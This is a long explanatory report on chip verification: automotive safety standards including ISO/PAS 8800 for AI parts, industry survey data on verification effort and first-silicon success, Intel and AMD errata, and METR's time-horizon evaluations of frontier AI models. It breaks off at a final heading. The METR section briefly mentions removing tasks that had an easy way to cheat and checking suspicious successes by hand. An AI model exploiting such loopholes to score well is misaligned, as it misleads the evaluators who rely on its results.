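ISO 26262's hardware metrics don't count design bugs. A team could have claimed credit in the single-point metric for the original Pentium's built-in test of its division table, even though that test accepted the wrong table every time.

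ISO 26262 classes design bugs as systematic faults. It requires methods meant to reduce them but sets no numerical target for them. DO-254 is mostly about preventing design errors, but it too prescribes activities and evidence. Under either standard, a wrong requirement can pass through design and verification, with a test confirming that the chip meets it.

A higher level is therefore evidence that a chip was checked more, but it doesn't establish that fewer bugs escaped. Neither standard requires companies to publish what the extra work cost or how many bugs it missed. Simply comparing bug counts with other projects could also mislead, because a company that must record every problem will probably report more of them.

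### Where machine learning did not fit

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component completely and check each step of the design against that specification. Salay and colleagues considered components that are trained models, such as pedestrian detectors. Nobody can completely define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so developers use a set of examples, which is always incomplete. The model will also make mistakes even when it works as intended. Retraining it on slightly different data can change its internal structure arbitrarily, so engineers may not be able to reuse earlier safety work.

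Some of the standard's methods still work for neural networks. Engineers can test a network at the limits of its input range and inject faults by changing its weights. Line-by-line code review needs adapting, and a rule against using one variable name for two purposes does not apply to a trained model.

Salay and colleagues recommended partial specifications where possible (such as "anything over nine feet tall is not a pedestrian"), several models trained on different data, and limits on what a model's output could make the car do. They advised against using one model for everything from camera to steering wheel, because an assessor could not divide it into parts.

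### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO extended its rules to machine learning in December 2024. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, doesn't set detailed requirements, because the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Each project must instead build an assurance argument, a reasoned case supported by evidence that the AI parts of the vehicle are acceptably safe. The document's clauses cover these kinds of evidence:

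- safety requirements for the AI system, including a definition of the inputs it should handle
- the design, checking and upkeep of the datasets
- tests of the model alone and within the larger system, both virtual and physical
- an analysis of the errors found and their causes
- monitoring after sale, with the argument re-evaluated periodically and fresh approval after retraining
- grounds for trusting the software used to train the model

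A chip team normally treats a failed requirement as a bug to fix. Under ISO/PAS 8800, if an AI model can't meet a requirement, the team may change the requirement or the system around the model, for example by restricting the conditions in which the feature operates.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to an AI model that estimates how full a car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which in the worst case releases gas into the passenger compartment. They added a simple non-AI monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block the model's output. ISO 26262 covers the monitor, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the model.

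The arrangement resembles Austin's small checker core, except that the monitor can only detect situations that look dangerous, whereas Austin's checker recomputes every answer. Skoglund and colleagues stress that a monitor takes over all of the model's safety requirements only if it can intervene in every kind of model failure. Otherwise the model keeps some of those requirements, and engineers need other evidence that it meets them, such as tests with deliberately disturbed sensor readings.

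*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for starting from measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates, and assuming that somebody has already derived them from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. The paper argues that existing standards don't yet make this possible for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions while the driver stays ready to take over.

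*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examined the use of language models in vehicles, including the hazard that a slow response from the model makes the car steer too late. It judged the measures in ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for such models, and noted that the document has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what people want. ISO listed the document for revision in February 2026, fourteen months after publishing it.

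## Industry surveys from 2002 to 2026: cost, schedules and first-silicon success

The nearest thing to industry-wide figures on what verification costs and how well it works is a series of surveys that began in 2002.

### Who answers and who pays

Collett International Research ran the first two surveys, in 2002 and 2004, among chip engineers in the United States and Canada. In 2007 Mentor Graphics, now the chip-design software business Siemens EDA, paid Far West Research to ask the same questions, again only in North America. According to Siemens' *Prologue* to the 2010 results, Mentor then hired Wilson Research Group, extended the survey worldwide and added engineers who work on FPGAs. Wilson has run a survey every two years since.

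Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, has written up the results since 2010, mostly in numbered blog posts. According to Siemens' *Prologue* to the 2022 results, Siemens writes the questions and analyses the answers, while Wilson surveys engineers and managers in the industry about their own projects. Siemens leaves its customer lists out of the sample, and each invitation carries a code that works only once. These precautions reduce the risk of a biased sample, but Siemens, which sells verification tools, still decides what to ask and how to explain the answers.

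Foster counts "spins", the manufacturing rounds a project needs before production. A project that needs only one spin has achieved first-silicon success. The measure applies only to IC/ASIC projects, which have their own chip manufactured, because FPGA projects load their design onto a chip they have bought.

First-silicon success is a rough measure of verification, because a project counts as a failure if the team orders a second round of chips only to reduce power consumption, and as a success if the team ships the first round with a known bug and a software workaround.

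### Effort and results since 2007

Most of the figures up to 2016 come from *Trends in Functional Verification* (Foster), and most of those for 2018 and 2020 come from *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020). All figures are for IC/ASIC projects, except the 2026 figures for project time and lateness, which also cover FPGA projects.

| Survey | Project time spent on verification | Verification engineers per designer | Projects behind schedule | First-silicon success |
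|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 46 percent | 0.6 | 68 percent | – |
| 2012 | 56 percent | 1.0 | 67 percent | – |
| 2014 | 56 or 57 percent | 1.1 | 61 percent | about 30 percent |
| 2016 | 54 or 55 percent | 1.1 | 69 percent | about 30 percent |
| 2018 | 53 percent | 1.0 | – | – |
| 2020 | 56 percent | 1.1 | 68 percent | 32 percent |
| 2022 | – | about 1 | 66 percent | 24 percent |
| 2024 | – | – | about 75 percent | 14.4 percent |
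| 2026 | about half | – | most | 5 percent |

The table leaves out 2010 because Foster found that one mailing list, made up of people on unusually advanced projects, had dominated the responses.

Verification has taken a little over half of project time since 2012, although designs have grown enormously. Foster called this remarkable in Siemens' *Part 8* of the 2018 results. A constant share can still mean more total work, and verification teams did grow. The average project's peak number of verification engineers rose from 4.8 in 2007 to 11.0 in 2014, while its peak number of designers rose only from 7.8 to about 10. Both numbers then barely changed until 2020. Some of the early growth may reflect a change in the survey's coverage, which was limited to North America in 2007.

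During those years of hiring, projects needed about as many spins as before, and about two-thirds still finished late. The survey compares each project with its own original plan, so Foster could not tell whether the better figure in 2014 reflected faster work, more cautious plans or an odd sample.

### Does verification take 70 percent of the effort?

Articles on verification often begin by claiming that it takes 70 percent of a project's effort. In *Part 3* of Siemens' 2022 survey results, Foster wrote that he knew of no credible source for the number. He thought asking engineers for the figure directly would be useless because they had all read the claim, so the survey measures time and staffing instead.

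None of the published averages in the table for verification's share of project time is above 57 percent. Payne (2023) reported in *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* that the share had held at about 70 percent since 2008, which is too high.

As a share of engineers' time, it is about right, because designers do a lot of checking too. In 2020 the average project had 11.4 verification engineers and 10.3 designers. The designers spent 47 percent of their time on checking, equivalent to 4.8 full-time engineers. Checking therefore took the time of 16.2 out of 21.7 engineers, or 75 percent. The same calculation gives 67 percent for 2007, 76 percent for 2012 and 75 percent for 2016.

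This is only an estimate. It uses peak staffing, and designers and verification engineers may not be busiest at the same time or for equally long. It also leaves out everyone else on the project, such as the engineers who lay out the wiring. The average also hides large differences between projects. According to Siemens' *Part 8* of the 2022 results, processor projects often have five verification engineers for each designer. If those designers also spent about half their time checking, verification would take more than 90 percent of the two groups' combined time.

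### Bigger designs and the teams that check them

Foster's 2020 slides divide projects by the number of logic gates in the design, leaving out memory.

| Gates | Designers | Verification engineers | Projects using emulation | Projects using formal property checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 million | 5.1 | 4.7 | 12 percent | 26 percent |
| 1 to 80 million | 8.3 | 8.3 | 19 percent | 41 percent |
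| Over 80 million | 16.3 | 17.6 | 47 percent | 55 percent |

Designs in the last row are at least 80 times as large as those in the first, but their teams have fewer than four times as many verification engineers. Better tools probably explain part of this, since teams with large designs use emulation and proof much more, but reuse probably explains more. In Siemens' *Part 8* of the 2020 results, Foster wrote that the projects spending the least time on verification typically assemble already-checked blocks, and that those spending the most have a lot of new design. The amount of new logic is therefore likely to be a better guide to verification work than the total gate count.

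In the 2014 survey, smaller designs were more likely than large ones to need a respin, and the maturity of a team's verification methods mattered far more than the size of its design (Tech Design Forum, *Smaller designs face greater risk of respins*).

The FPGA results give some support to this. Foster asks FPGA teams how many serious bugs reached production, and 83 percent of projects had at least one in 2020, up from 78 percent in 2016. Projects with no such bugs had used the standard methods somewhat more often. Of these projects, 62 percent used code coverage, 54 percent used functional coverage and 37 percent used constrained random testing, compared with 52, 47 and 32 percent of projects with such bugs. The differences all point the same way but are small, and teams that measure coverage may also be more careful in other ways.

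### Why chips need another round

Logic and functional errors have been the leading cause of respins throughout the series, but the size of their share is uncertain. Fitzpatrick (2005), who worked for Mentor, took a figure of 75 percent from the Collett studies. In *Spec + RTL + Coverage = Success*, joconnor, a user of the trade site SemiWiki, read about 55 percent for 2004 and 48 percent for 2012 off Mentor's slides. Neither source is first-hand, and they may define the share differently.

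Several causes can contribute to one respin, so the percentages in a given year can add up to more than 100.

| Survey | Main findings on causes |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Logic errors lead; a jump in power problems, including voltage lost in the chip's own wiring |
| 2018 | Logic and clocking errors less common than in 2012; more trouble with signal timing, voltage loss and circuits that mix analog and digital signals |
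| 2020 | Logic errors lead; tuning of analog circuits 41 percent, safety features 11 percent, security features 10 percent |
| 2022 | In order: logic, analog, power, clocking, manufacturing yield |
| 2026 | Logic errors still a major cause; firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing also reported |

Analog circuits handle continuously varying signals, such as a radio wave or the voltage from a sensor, and checking RTL does not cover them. When first-silicon success slipped in 2018, Foster attributed it to faults other than logic errors. He wrote in Siemens' *Part 12* of that year's results that the industry's work on functional verification seemed to be reducing logic errors. Analog problems jumped in 2020, and not only in the newest manufacturing processes, according to Siemens' *Part 12* for that year.

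In the surveys, engineers most often attribute logic errors to design mistakes, followed by specifications that changed or were wrong or incomplete. Payne noted that engineers blamed reused blocks less often than design mistakes. This doesn't show that reuse is safe, because an engineer who connects two good blocks wrongly may well record the error as a design mistake.

### From 32 percent to 5

In Siemens' *Part 12* of the 2022 results, Foster wrote that about 30 percent of projects had achieved first-silicon success over the previous twenty years, and that 24 percent was the lowest figure on record. The success rate fell to 14.4 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2026.

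Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), published on Siemens' training site, had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on IC/ASIC projects and 284 on FPGAs. Five percent of the IC/ASIC group is 16 projects. The study reported that verification took roughly half of project time, that most projects were late and that more FPGA projects had let bugs reach production.

The survey series has a break between 2022 and 2024. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that until 2022 Siemens recruited people from industry mailing lists, including Verification Academy's own membership. In 2024 it switched to a company that supplies survey participants and screens them for relevant experience. The recurring questions kept the same wording, but the respondents changed, and more of them now seem to have responsibilities for whole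 systems. Siemens advises against treating results from before and after the switch as exact measurements of the same population.

Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) described recruitment from industry lists, as in earlier years, and called 14 percent the lowest figure in two decades. The later paper is the better guide because it was written specifically to explain the change.

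The 2022 and 2024 figures, 24 and 14.4 percent, are therefore not directly comparable. The 2020 and 2022 figures are more comparable, as are those for 2024 and 2026, because Siemens used one recruitment method for the first two surveys and another for the last two. First-silicon success fell from 32 to 24 percent between 2020 and 2022, and from 14.4 to 5 percent between 2024 and 2026, so the change in method cannot explain the whole decline.

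The latest fall, from 14.4 to 5 percent, is also unlikely to be due to chance. The 5 percent figure comes from 320 projects, which gives it the usual margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. If about half of the 597 participants in 2024 worked on IC/ASIC projects, the margin around 14.4 percent is about 4 points, and the two ranges do not overlap. A bigger worry is that unusually many people skipped certain questions in 2024, while no more than about 10 percent skipped any one question in 2026.

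### Explanations for the fall

Foster thinks the nature of the problem has changed. For most of the past twenty years, he argues, better methods kept pace with larger designs, and first-silicon success stayed fairly stable. Now more of the risk comes from how hardware, firmware, software workloads and power management affect one another. Separate teams may check each of these, and Verification Academy points out that some interactions are not written down until engineers try to start the first chips.

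This is consistent with the failures of reused blocks described earlier and with the 2026 respin causes, but the earlier surveys complicate it. The share of IC/ASIC designs with at least one embedded processor was 72 percent in 2016, 68 percent in 2020 and 74 percent in 2022. First-silicon success fell from 32 to 24 percent between 2020 and 2022, while the share of designs with processors rose only slightly. In 2026 almost every participant reported a design with a processor. Either designs changed very quickly after 2022 or the new recruitment method reached people who work on different chips.

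The mix of projects may also have changed between 2024 and 2026, even though both surveys recruited participants the same way. More people working on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators now take part, and these are among the hardest chips to build. Comparing first-silicon success for the same type of chip in both years would show how much this matters.

Another explanation is that less experienced companies have started designing chips. In *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (Siemens, September 2025), Foster wrote that the decline was especially pronounced among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy their chips. They hire good engineers but lack the habits that chip makers built over decades, and some come from software, where they can fix a product after shipping it. He gave no separate success rates for these companies,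 so we can't calculate how much of the decline they caused.

Some teams may also plan a second manufacturing round from the start, for example to get early chips to software developers or to tune analog circuits. Counting spins would classify these projects as failures even though nothing went wrong. Planned respins could explain the recent fall in first-silicon success only if they had become much more common, and there is no survey evidence that they have.

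In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Foster wrote that the data did not establish that processors, AI acceleration, safety, security or any other single factor had lowered first-silicon success. He asked only whether the industry had entered "a new operating state". Siemens' *Questa One SFV* (2025), a slide deck marketing a formal verification product, was less careful. It used the 2024 results to argue that spending more on traditional verification was "a demonstrated failure". The survey cannot support that claim, because nobody knows how those projects would have done with less verification.

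### AI in verification teams

The 2026 survey was the first to ask about AI. Of the 604 participants, 82.8 percent said they used it beyond trials and pilot projects, far more than the 9.0 percent who had integrated it broadly.

The most common use of AI was finding the causes of failures. Help with this would save the most time, since verification engineers spent 41 percent of their time on debugging in 2020, more than on anything else. Writing testbenches and tests came next, followed by building and analysing coverage lists. The benefits participants reported most often were higher productivity and faster debugging. The main obstacles, which did not include cost, were connecting AI to existing tools, getting enough good data, and trusting or understanding its answers.

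Siemens EDA defined AI broadly enough to include older machine-learning and optimisation methods, so the 82.8 percent figure is not a good measure of language-model use in particular. A team whose simulation software automatically chooses which tests to rerun could count as a user.

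## Bugs that reached customers: Intel and AMD errata

First-silicon success covers only the faults that send a design back to the factory. Other bugs stay in the chips that go on sale. Customers and researchers find some of them later, and the makers know about others before sales begin. Intel and AMD publish lists of these bugs, called errata, and update them for years. AMD defines an erratum as a deviation from the product's specification. Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2007) wrote that almost every modern processor has tens or even hundreds of errata.

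### One entry in full

AMD (2025) lists 66 errata in its revision guide for the EPYC 9004 series of server processors. Erratum 1321 concerns virtual machines, simulated computers that let one server work for many customers. The Secure Nested Paging feature protects a virtual machine's memory from the software that manages the server. System software turns the feature on by writing to a control register.

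The bug occurs when software changes the feature's bit in that register from 0 to 1 while one of the two threads sharing the core has a non-zero value in a second register. The second register holds the address where the processor saves its own state before it starts a virtual machine. The processor should accept the write, but instead it raises a general protection fault, its usual response when software tries something forbidden, while the computer is starting.

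AMD's workaround is to set the second register to zero on both threads before turning the feature on. AMD wrote "No fix planned", so the bug will remain in these chips for good, but only people who write start-up and operating-system software need to know about it.

Other entries give much less detail. In erratum 1441, AMD warns that the processor may not correctly store all the data that a device writes to memory, corrupting data. AMD does not describe the conditions that trigger the bug, and says only that system software may contain the workaround.

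Some errata are trivial. The processor keeps recently used address translations in a table with 24 columns, or "ways". When it reports a fault in this table, the top bit of the way number is always 0, so a fault in way 20 appears in the log as a fault in way 4.

### Sorting 2,563 entries

Solt and colleagues, who later built the Cascade fuzzer, collected the published errata for the first twelve generations of Intel's Core processors and for AMD's processors since 2008. Their database, *RemembERR* (2022), started with 2,563 entries. Many were duplicates, repeated within one document or across the documents for several chips. Merging them left 1,128 unique errata.

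| Maker | Entries | Unique errata | Entries per erratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 2,057 | 743 | 2.8 |
| AMD | 506 | 385 | 1.3 |

They labelled each erratum's triggers (what has to happen), contexts (the mode the processor has to be in) and effects (what goes wrong). Each label has three levels. A trigger might be "write the value 5 to this control register" at the most concrete level, "a configuration write to a control register" at the next, and "dynamic configuration" at the top. The middle level has 60 categories. Two researchers labelled every erratum separately, then settled their disagreements over seven rounds, which took each of them about 30 hours.

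Of the unique errata, 49 percent need at least two different kinds of trigger. Solt and colleagues concluded that tests with only one condition miss almost half of the documented bugs. The makers' tests also missed the other half, since those bugs reached customers too. A bug with one kind of trigger can still be hard to find if it depends on timing, and AMD often mentions only "a highly specific and detailed set of internal timing conditions".

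The most frequent triggers were writes to control registers, changes of power state, and power throttling, in which the processor slows down to use less electricity. Similarly, Intel's Banias team found many of its last bugs in functions such as power saving.

The project also reports in its summary that more than two-thirds of errata occur in virtual machines or in System Management Mode, a special mode for firmware. This seems too high for a share of all errata, because only three of the first 24 entries in AMD's EPYC 9004 guide involve a virtual machine's activity and none mention System Management Mode. The figure may instead be a share of the errata that need a special context to occur.

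Intel suggested no workaround for 35.9 percent of its errata, and AMD suggested none for 28.1 percent of its own, or about 375 bugs in all. Many of these are probably harmless. Fifteen of the same 24 EPYC entries have no workaround. AMD expects six of those to have no effect on the system, and most of the other nine involve wrong or missing diagnostic reports.

Some bugs survived through 11 chip generations because designers reused the blocks that contained them. Leaving a bug in place can also be sensible when there is an easy workaround, since correcting the RTL gains little and may introduce another bug, as some Pentium 4 fixes did.

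### Do errata rise with complexity?

The number of published errata has not grown in proportion to the number of transistors. Narayanasamy and colleagues counted 63 errata in AMD's August 2005 list for the Athlon 64 and Opteron. The EPYC 9004 list has 66, although the largest EPYC 9004 processor has several hundred times as many transistors as those earlier chips. Intel's December 2005 list for the 90-nanometre Pentium 4 had 109.

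This is partly because chips contain many copies of the same circuits. Cache, as on the Pentium 4, adds little logic to check, and the dozens of cores in a server processor are copies of one or two designs. New features seem to matter more than size. In the Pentium 4 list, 12 errata concerned hyper-threading (running two programs on one core), 12 concerned the extension to 64 bits, and 9 concerned support for virtual machines. These three recent additions made up about 30 percent of the list, allowing for a few errata that may count under more than one heading.

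For the Core generations, *RemembERR* gives an average. Intel's 743 unique errata over twelve generations come to about 62 new ones per generation.

The errata lists also grow over time. MIT's lecture slides *Fuzzing* cite a count by Hicks and colleagues of 136 errata over four years, or about three a month. AMD (2025) published a guide to the next server family, the EPYC 9005 series, and the guide's revision history gives a discovery curve to compare with the older one.

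| Months after the first public guide | EPYC 9004 | EPYC 9005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 28 | 26 |
| 2 | – | 35 |
| 4 | – | 39 |
| 5 | about 43 | – |
| 6 | – | 45 |
| 35 | 66 | – |

The table counts only errata that were still listed in 2025. Two of the EPYC 9004 entries do not appear in the revision history, so the first two figures in that column are approximate.

At about the same age, the two families had almost the same number of published bugs. The latest totals, 66 for the older family and 45 for the newer, therefore don't show that the newer one is much less buggy. The same-age comparison is only weak evidence that the number of published bugs per generation has stayed level, because both families come from one maker and the newer guide covers only six months.

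### Why the counts mislead

Even the dates in these curves are unreliable. The two AMD guides share 13 errata. Ten of those appeared in the EPYC 9005 guide between January and July 2025, but AMD did not add them to the older family's guide until November 2025, when a single update took that guide from 43 errata to 66. AMD therefore knew about at least ten of the added bugs months before they appear in the older family's curve.

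Makers also remove errata from their lists. AMD deletes errata that it has resolved in later revisions of a chip, and may delete or renumber others that it has reconsidered. Intel (2025) published 32 revisions of its list for the 12th-generation Core processors between October 2021 and August 2025. It added ten errata in the first four months and removed two. According to Luu's *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015*, Intel also reserves the right to remove errata once it stops selling that version of a chip, after which customers have to ask for them.

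Intel and AMD describe errata as faults that may make a product deviate from its published specifications. This definition leaves out some serious problems. The Spectre attack, for example, extracted secrets from processors that computed the specified results, so a chipmaker could leave it off its errata list. Intel's errata document also has sections for changes and clarifications to the specification, so Intel can resolve a mismatch between chip and manual by correcting the manual.

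An erratum may also describe a bug that no customer will encounter. Narayanasamy and colleagues found that about a quarter of the Pentium 4's errata, and a sixth of AMD's, had appeared only in the manufacturers' artificial tests. Of the 45 errata for the EPYC 9005, 13 affect the counters and sampling tools that programmers use to measure performance. Another describes a bug that can corrupt the processor's state during a string instruction, but a count of errata gives it the same weight as each of those 13.

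People find more bugs in the chips they study most. A popular server processor runs in large data centres whose owners investigate unexplained crashes, and security researchers prefer targets that many people use. A chip with few buyers may have a short errata list because few people have looked. Neither Intel nor AMD publishes how many engineers search for bugs after a launch, so outsiders can't adjust the errata counts for search effort.

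### Did Intel cut its checking?

Luu, an engineer who had worked for a maker of Intel-compatible processors, argued that Intel's processors had shown some serious bugs in 2015 and that more would follow. He gave two recent examples. Ben Serebrin and Jan Beulic had found that a program in a virtual machine could send the processor into an endless microcode loop, hanging the whole server and every other customer's work on it. Others had found that Prime95, a program for stress-testing computers, could freeze Intel's 6th-generation Core processors.

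The causes he offered were that processors had become too complex to test well and that Intel seemed to be spending less on validation. He also thought the risks had changed, because attackers do not run random code. Intel could argue that a random division would almost never trigger the Pentium bug, but attackers who find the rare sequence that hangs a server can use it every day.

The evidence for cuts at Intel came mostly from anonymous comments made after Luu published. One commenter, who claimed to have worked in an Intel validation group, described a meeting in late 2013 at which a senior manager wanted validation to go faster because competitors making Arm chips took less time. Luu could not confirm this. Another commenter called the account accurate, but had left Intel in mid-2013, before the meeting. An acquaintance of Luu's had not heard the speech but remembered managers talking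 constantly about "velocity". Luu also heard that formal verification engineers had left around then, for reasons including fear of redundancy and better pay at Apple.

However, Bar Kama and Kaivola's account suggests that Intel never stopped formally verifying its execution units, though it could still have cut testing of other units.

Serious bugs continued, as Luu had predicted. His later updates include a hyper-threading bug in Intel's Skylake and Kaby Lake processors (the 6th and 7th Core generations), which led the Linux distributor Debian to advise users to turn hyper-threading off. ÆPIC Leak followed in 2022. This bug in the 10th to 12th generations threatened data in Intel's protected memory areas, according to Wilson's *ÆPIC Leak is an Architectural CPU Bug*. In 2024 Wikner and Razavi found a microcode bug in three Core generations and two generations of Xeon server chips. An instruction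 meant to stop old branch predictions from affecting later programs did not work properly, according to Slashdot's *Spectre Flaws Still Haunt Intel, AMD as Researchers Found Fresh Attack Method*.

These cases do not show that cuts caused the bugs. Spectre exploits speculative execution, which Intel had used since the Pentium Pro. Luu's 2024 example, crashes in 13th- and 14th-generation desktop chips, seemed to come from high clock speeds and power settings, which functional verification does not test. AMD had serious bugs in the same years, including one that let a virtual machine take over its host and another that crashed early Ryzen processors during heavy compilation. That suggests causes common to both companies, such as chip complexity and closer attention from outsiders.

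Intel disputes the general picture. It reports in *Breaking the Root of Trust* that its own researchers found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it mitigated in 2024, and that outsiders have found ten vulnerabilities in AMD's newest platforms since early 2023. Intel chose this comparison, which covers only who found the security flaws. Validation still missed any flaw that Intel's researchers found in a chip already on sale.

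A fair test of Luu's explanation would compare how many bugs of similar severity were found in chips designed before and after 2013, over the same number of years on sale. His forecast has held up, but without such a test, his account of Intel's cuts remains plausible and unproven.

### Repairing chips already sold

Chip makers seldom replace faulty chips (the Pentium recall was an exception), so most repairs change software instead. Narayanasamy and colleagues classified the 2005 errata by which existing repair would work for each.

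| Repair | AMD64 | Pentium 4 |
|---|---|---|
| BIOS change or microcode patch, with every feature kept | 14.2 percent | 28.4 percent |
| Change to the operating system or other software | 12.6 percent | 7.3 percent |
| Turning a feature off | 42.4 percent | 27.3 percent |
| None | 25.3 percent | 33.9 percent |

The remaining few percent were unimportant or left the chip hanging until a timer restarted it. *RemembERR* reports similar shares of errata with no repair for 2008 to 2022 (28.1 percent for AMD and 35.9 percent for Intel), although the two studies classified errata differently.

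Operating systems can sometimes avoid a bug that nobody fully understands. Matt Dillon, a developer of the DragonFly BSD operating system, found that early Ryzen chips failed when the system returned from an interrupt to code near the top of a program's memory. The failure happened almost immediately, but when he moved the code slightly lower, it took a few hours to appear, and after a larger move it took a day. He then moved the code further still, and the system survived an overnight test, which was too short to show that the failure had gone because the previous position had lasted a day. Dillon called his change a temporary workaround.

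AMD also has a formal way to tell operating systems which workarounds they need. Start-up software sets bits in a register, each 1 if the chip has a particular erratum and 0 if the hardware has corrected it. In both EPYC families the five defined bits are reserved and must be zero, so the register flags no errata on those chips.

The 2006 proposal by Narayanasamy and colleagues was to build a programmable error detector into each processor. When the maker later learned of a bug, it would send customers a "signature", a list of events that together could cause the error and the time within which they must all occur. One AMD erratum shows how this would work. If an interrupt arrived while the processor was entering a low-power state called C2, the processor ignored it until something else, such as a timer, woke it up. AMD's workaround was not to use C2 at all. With the detector, the repair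 would have these steps:

1. The maker distributes a signature with two events, "an interrupt arrives" and "the processor is entering C2".
2. One circuit compares signals inside the chip with the signature and notes the time when each event occurs.
3. A second circuit checks whether both events fell within the allowed time.
4. If they did, the processor hands control to a hypervisor, the software layer that runs virtual machines, which makes sure that the interrupt gets an immediate response.

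The rest of the time, the processor can use C2 normally. For other bugs, the detector could make the processor discard its unfinished instructions and run them again with gaps between them, so that the events that trigger the bug no longer coincide. It might sometimes do this unnecessarily, which would slow the processor slightly but not cause errors.

Narayanasamy and colleagues estimated that the detector would cut the share of errata with no repair to 4.7 percent for AMD and 16.5 percent for the Pentium 4. About 13 percent of AMD errata and 12 percent of Pentium 4 errata would still require turning a feature off. The AMD chip would need to monitor about 41 signals.

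These figures come from errata sheets, not from a working chip, and they benefit from hindsight. The researchers picked the signals by studying the bugs that the signals then covered, while a designer would have to choose them before knowing any of the bugs. In *CASPAR*, Wagner and Bertacco proposed hardware patching for multicore processors, where a bug may involve events in more than one core.

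AMD's recent guides still include the older remedies. One EPYC 9004 workaround marks a block of memory addresses as reserved so that nothing uses it. Another, for an error light that may show the wrong state, is to leave the eighth disk position on each controller empty. The patching mechanism also has an erratum, in which loading a microcode patch while the core's other thread is halted may cause unpredictable behaviour.

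Errata lists also leave out some consequences of patched bugs. After one bug reached customers of the company where Luu had worked, some computer makers had to retest their products with the patched microcode, and another refused to deal with the company for about five years. Luu also pointed out that many devices never receive a patch, so a security bug in their processors lasts as long as the devices do.

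## Frontier AI models and the growth of evaluation effort

Schubert estimated that each generation of Intel processors had three to four times as many bugs to find before manufacture as the one before. There is no equivalent series for AI models, because a test usually produces a score rather than a list of faults. It is easier to look at how long people take to build the tests, what the computing costs, and how many weeks pass before there is a result.

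The best-documented case is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, the most capable of their time. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR has a staff of 30 and is funded mainly by private philanthropies. The big AI companies give it computing credits but no money.

### How METR measures a model

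*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, METR's best-known result for each model. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

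METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. METR calls this baselining. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so two hours and eight hours average to four.
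3. The model attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed at 89 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of eight-hour tasks and 33 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would be only two hours.

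The curve hides a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR needs about 1,000 runs to test one model. In theory these take a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because staff first have to get the model working with the tools it needs, then restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, repair faulty tasks and check suspicious successes by hand. METR lacks the capacity to do this for every release. When it updated its list in May 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

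### Running out of hard tasks

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The original suite had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second version with 228, after adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 of the existing tasks or their time estimates. Most of the repaired or removed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat.

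The new version had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Long tasks are scarce partly because the suite grew out of the tasks behind the original calculation, which had mostly taken METR's contractors eight hours or less (METR, 2026). New ones are also expensive, because someone has to design a day or more of coherent work, make it possible to score automatically and pay several people to do it.

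Doubling the number of long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals for a while. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon under the old suite to 2.3 times under the new one. But in February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explained that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit. He concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artefact. In May, METR added a notice that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

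With so few hard tasks, choices in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but changed those of older models less. The January update, which changed the tasks, had moved some estimates further, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent.

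Time horizons may be an uneven measure of AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 AI models, without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs for longer ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

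In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed were a very small, biased sample. The sampling problem gets harder to fix as tasks get longer, because a larger sample means paying more people for days of work.

### Three horizons for one model

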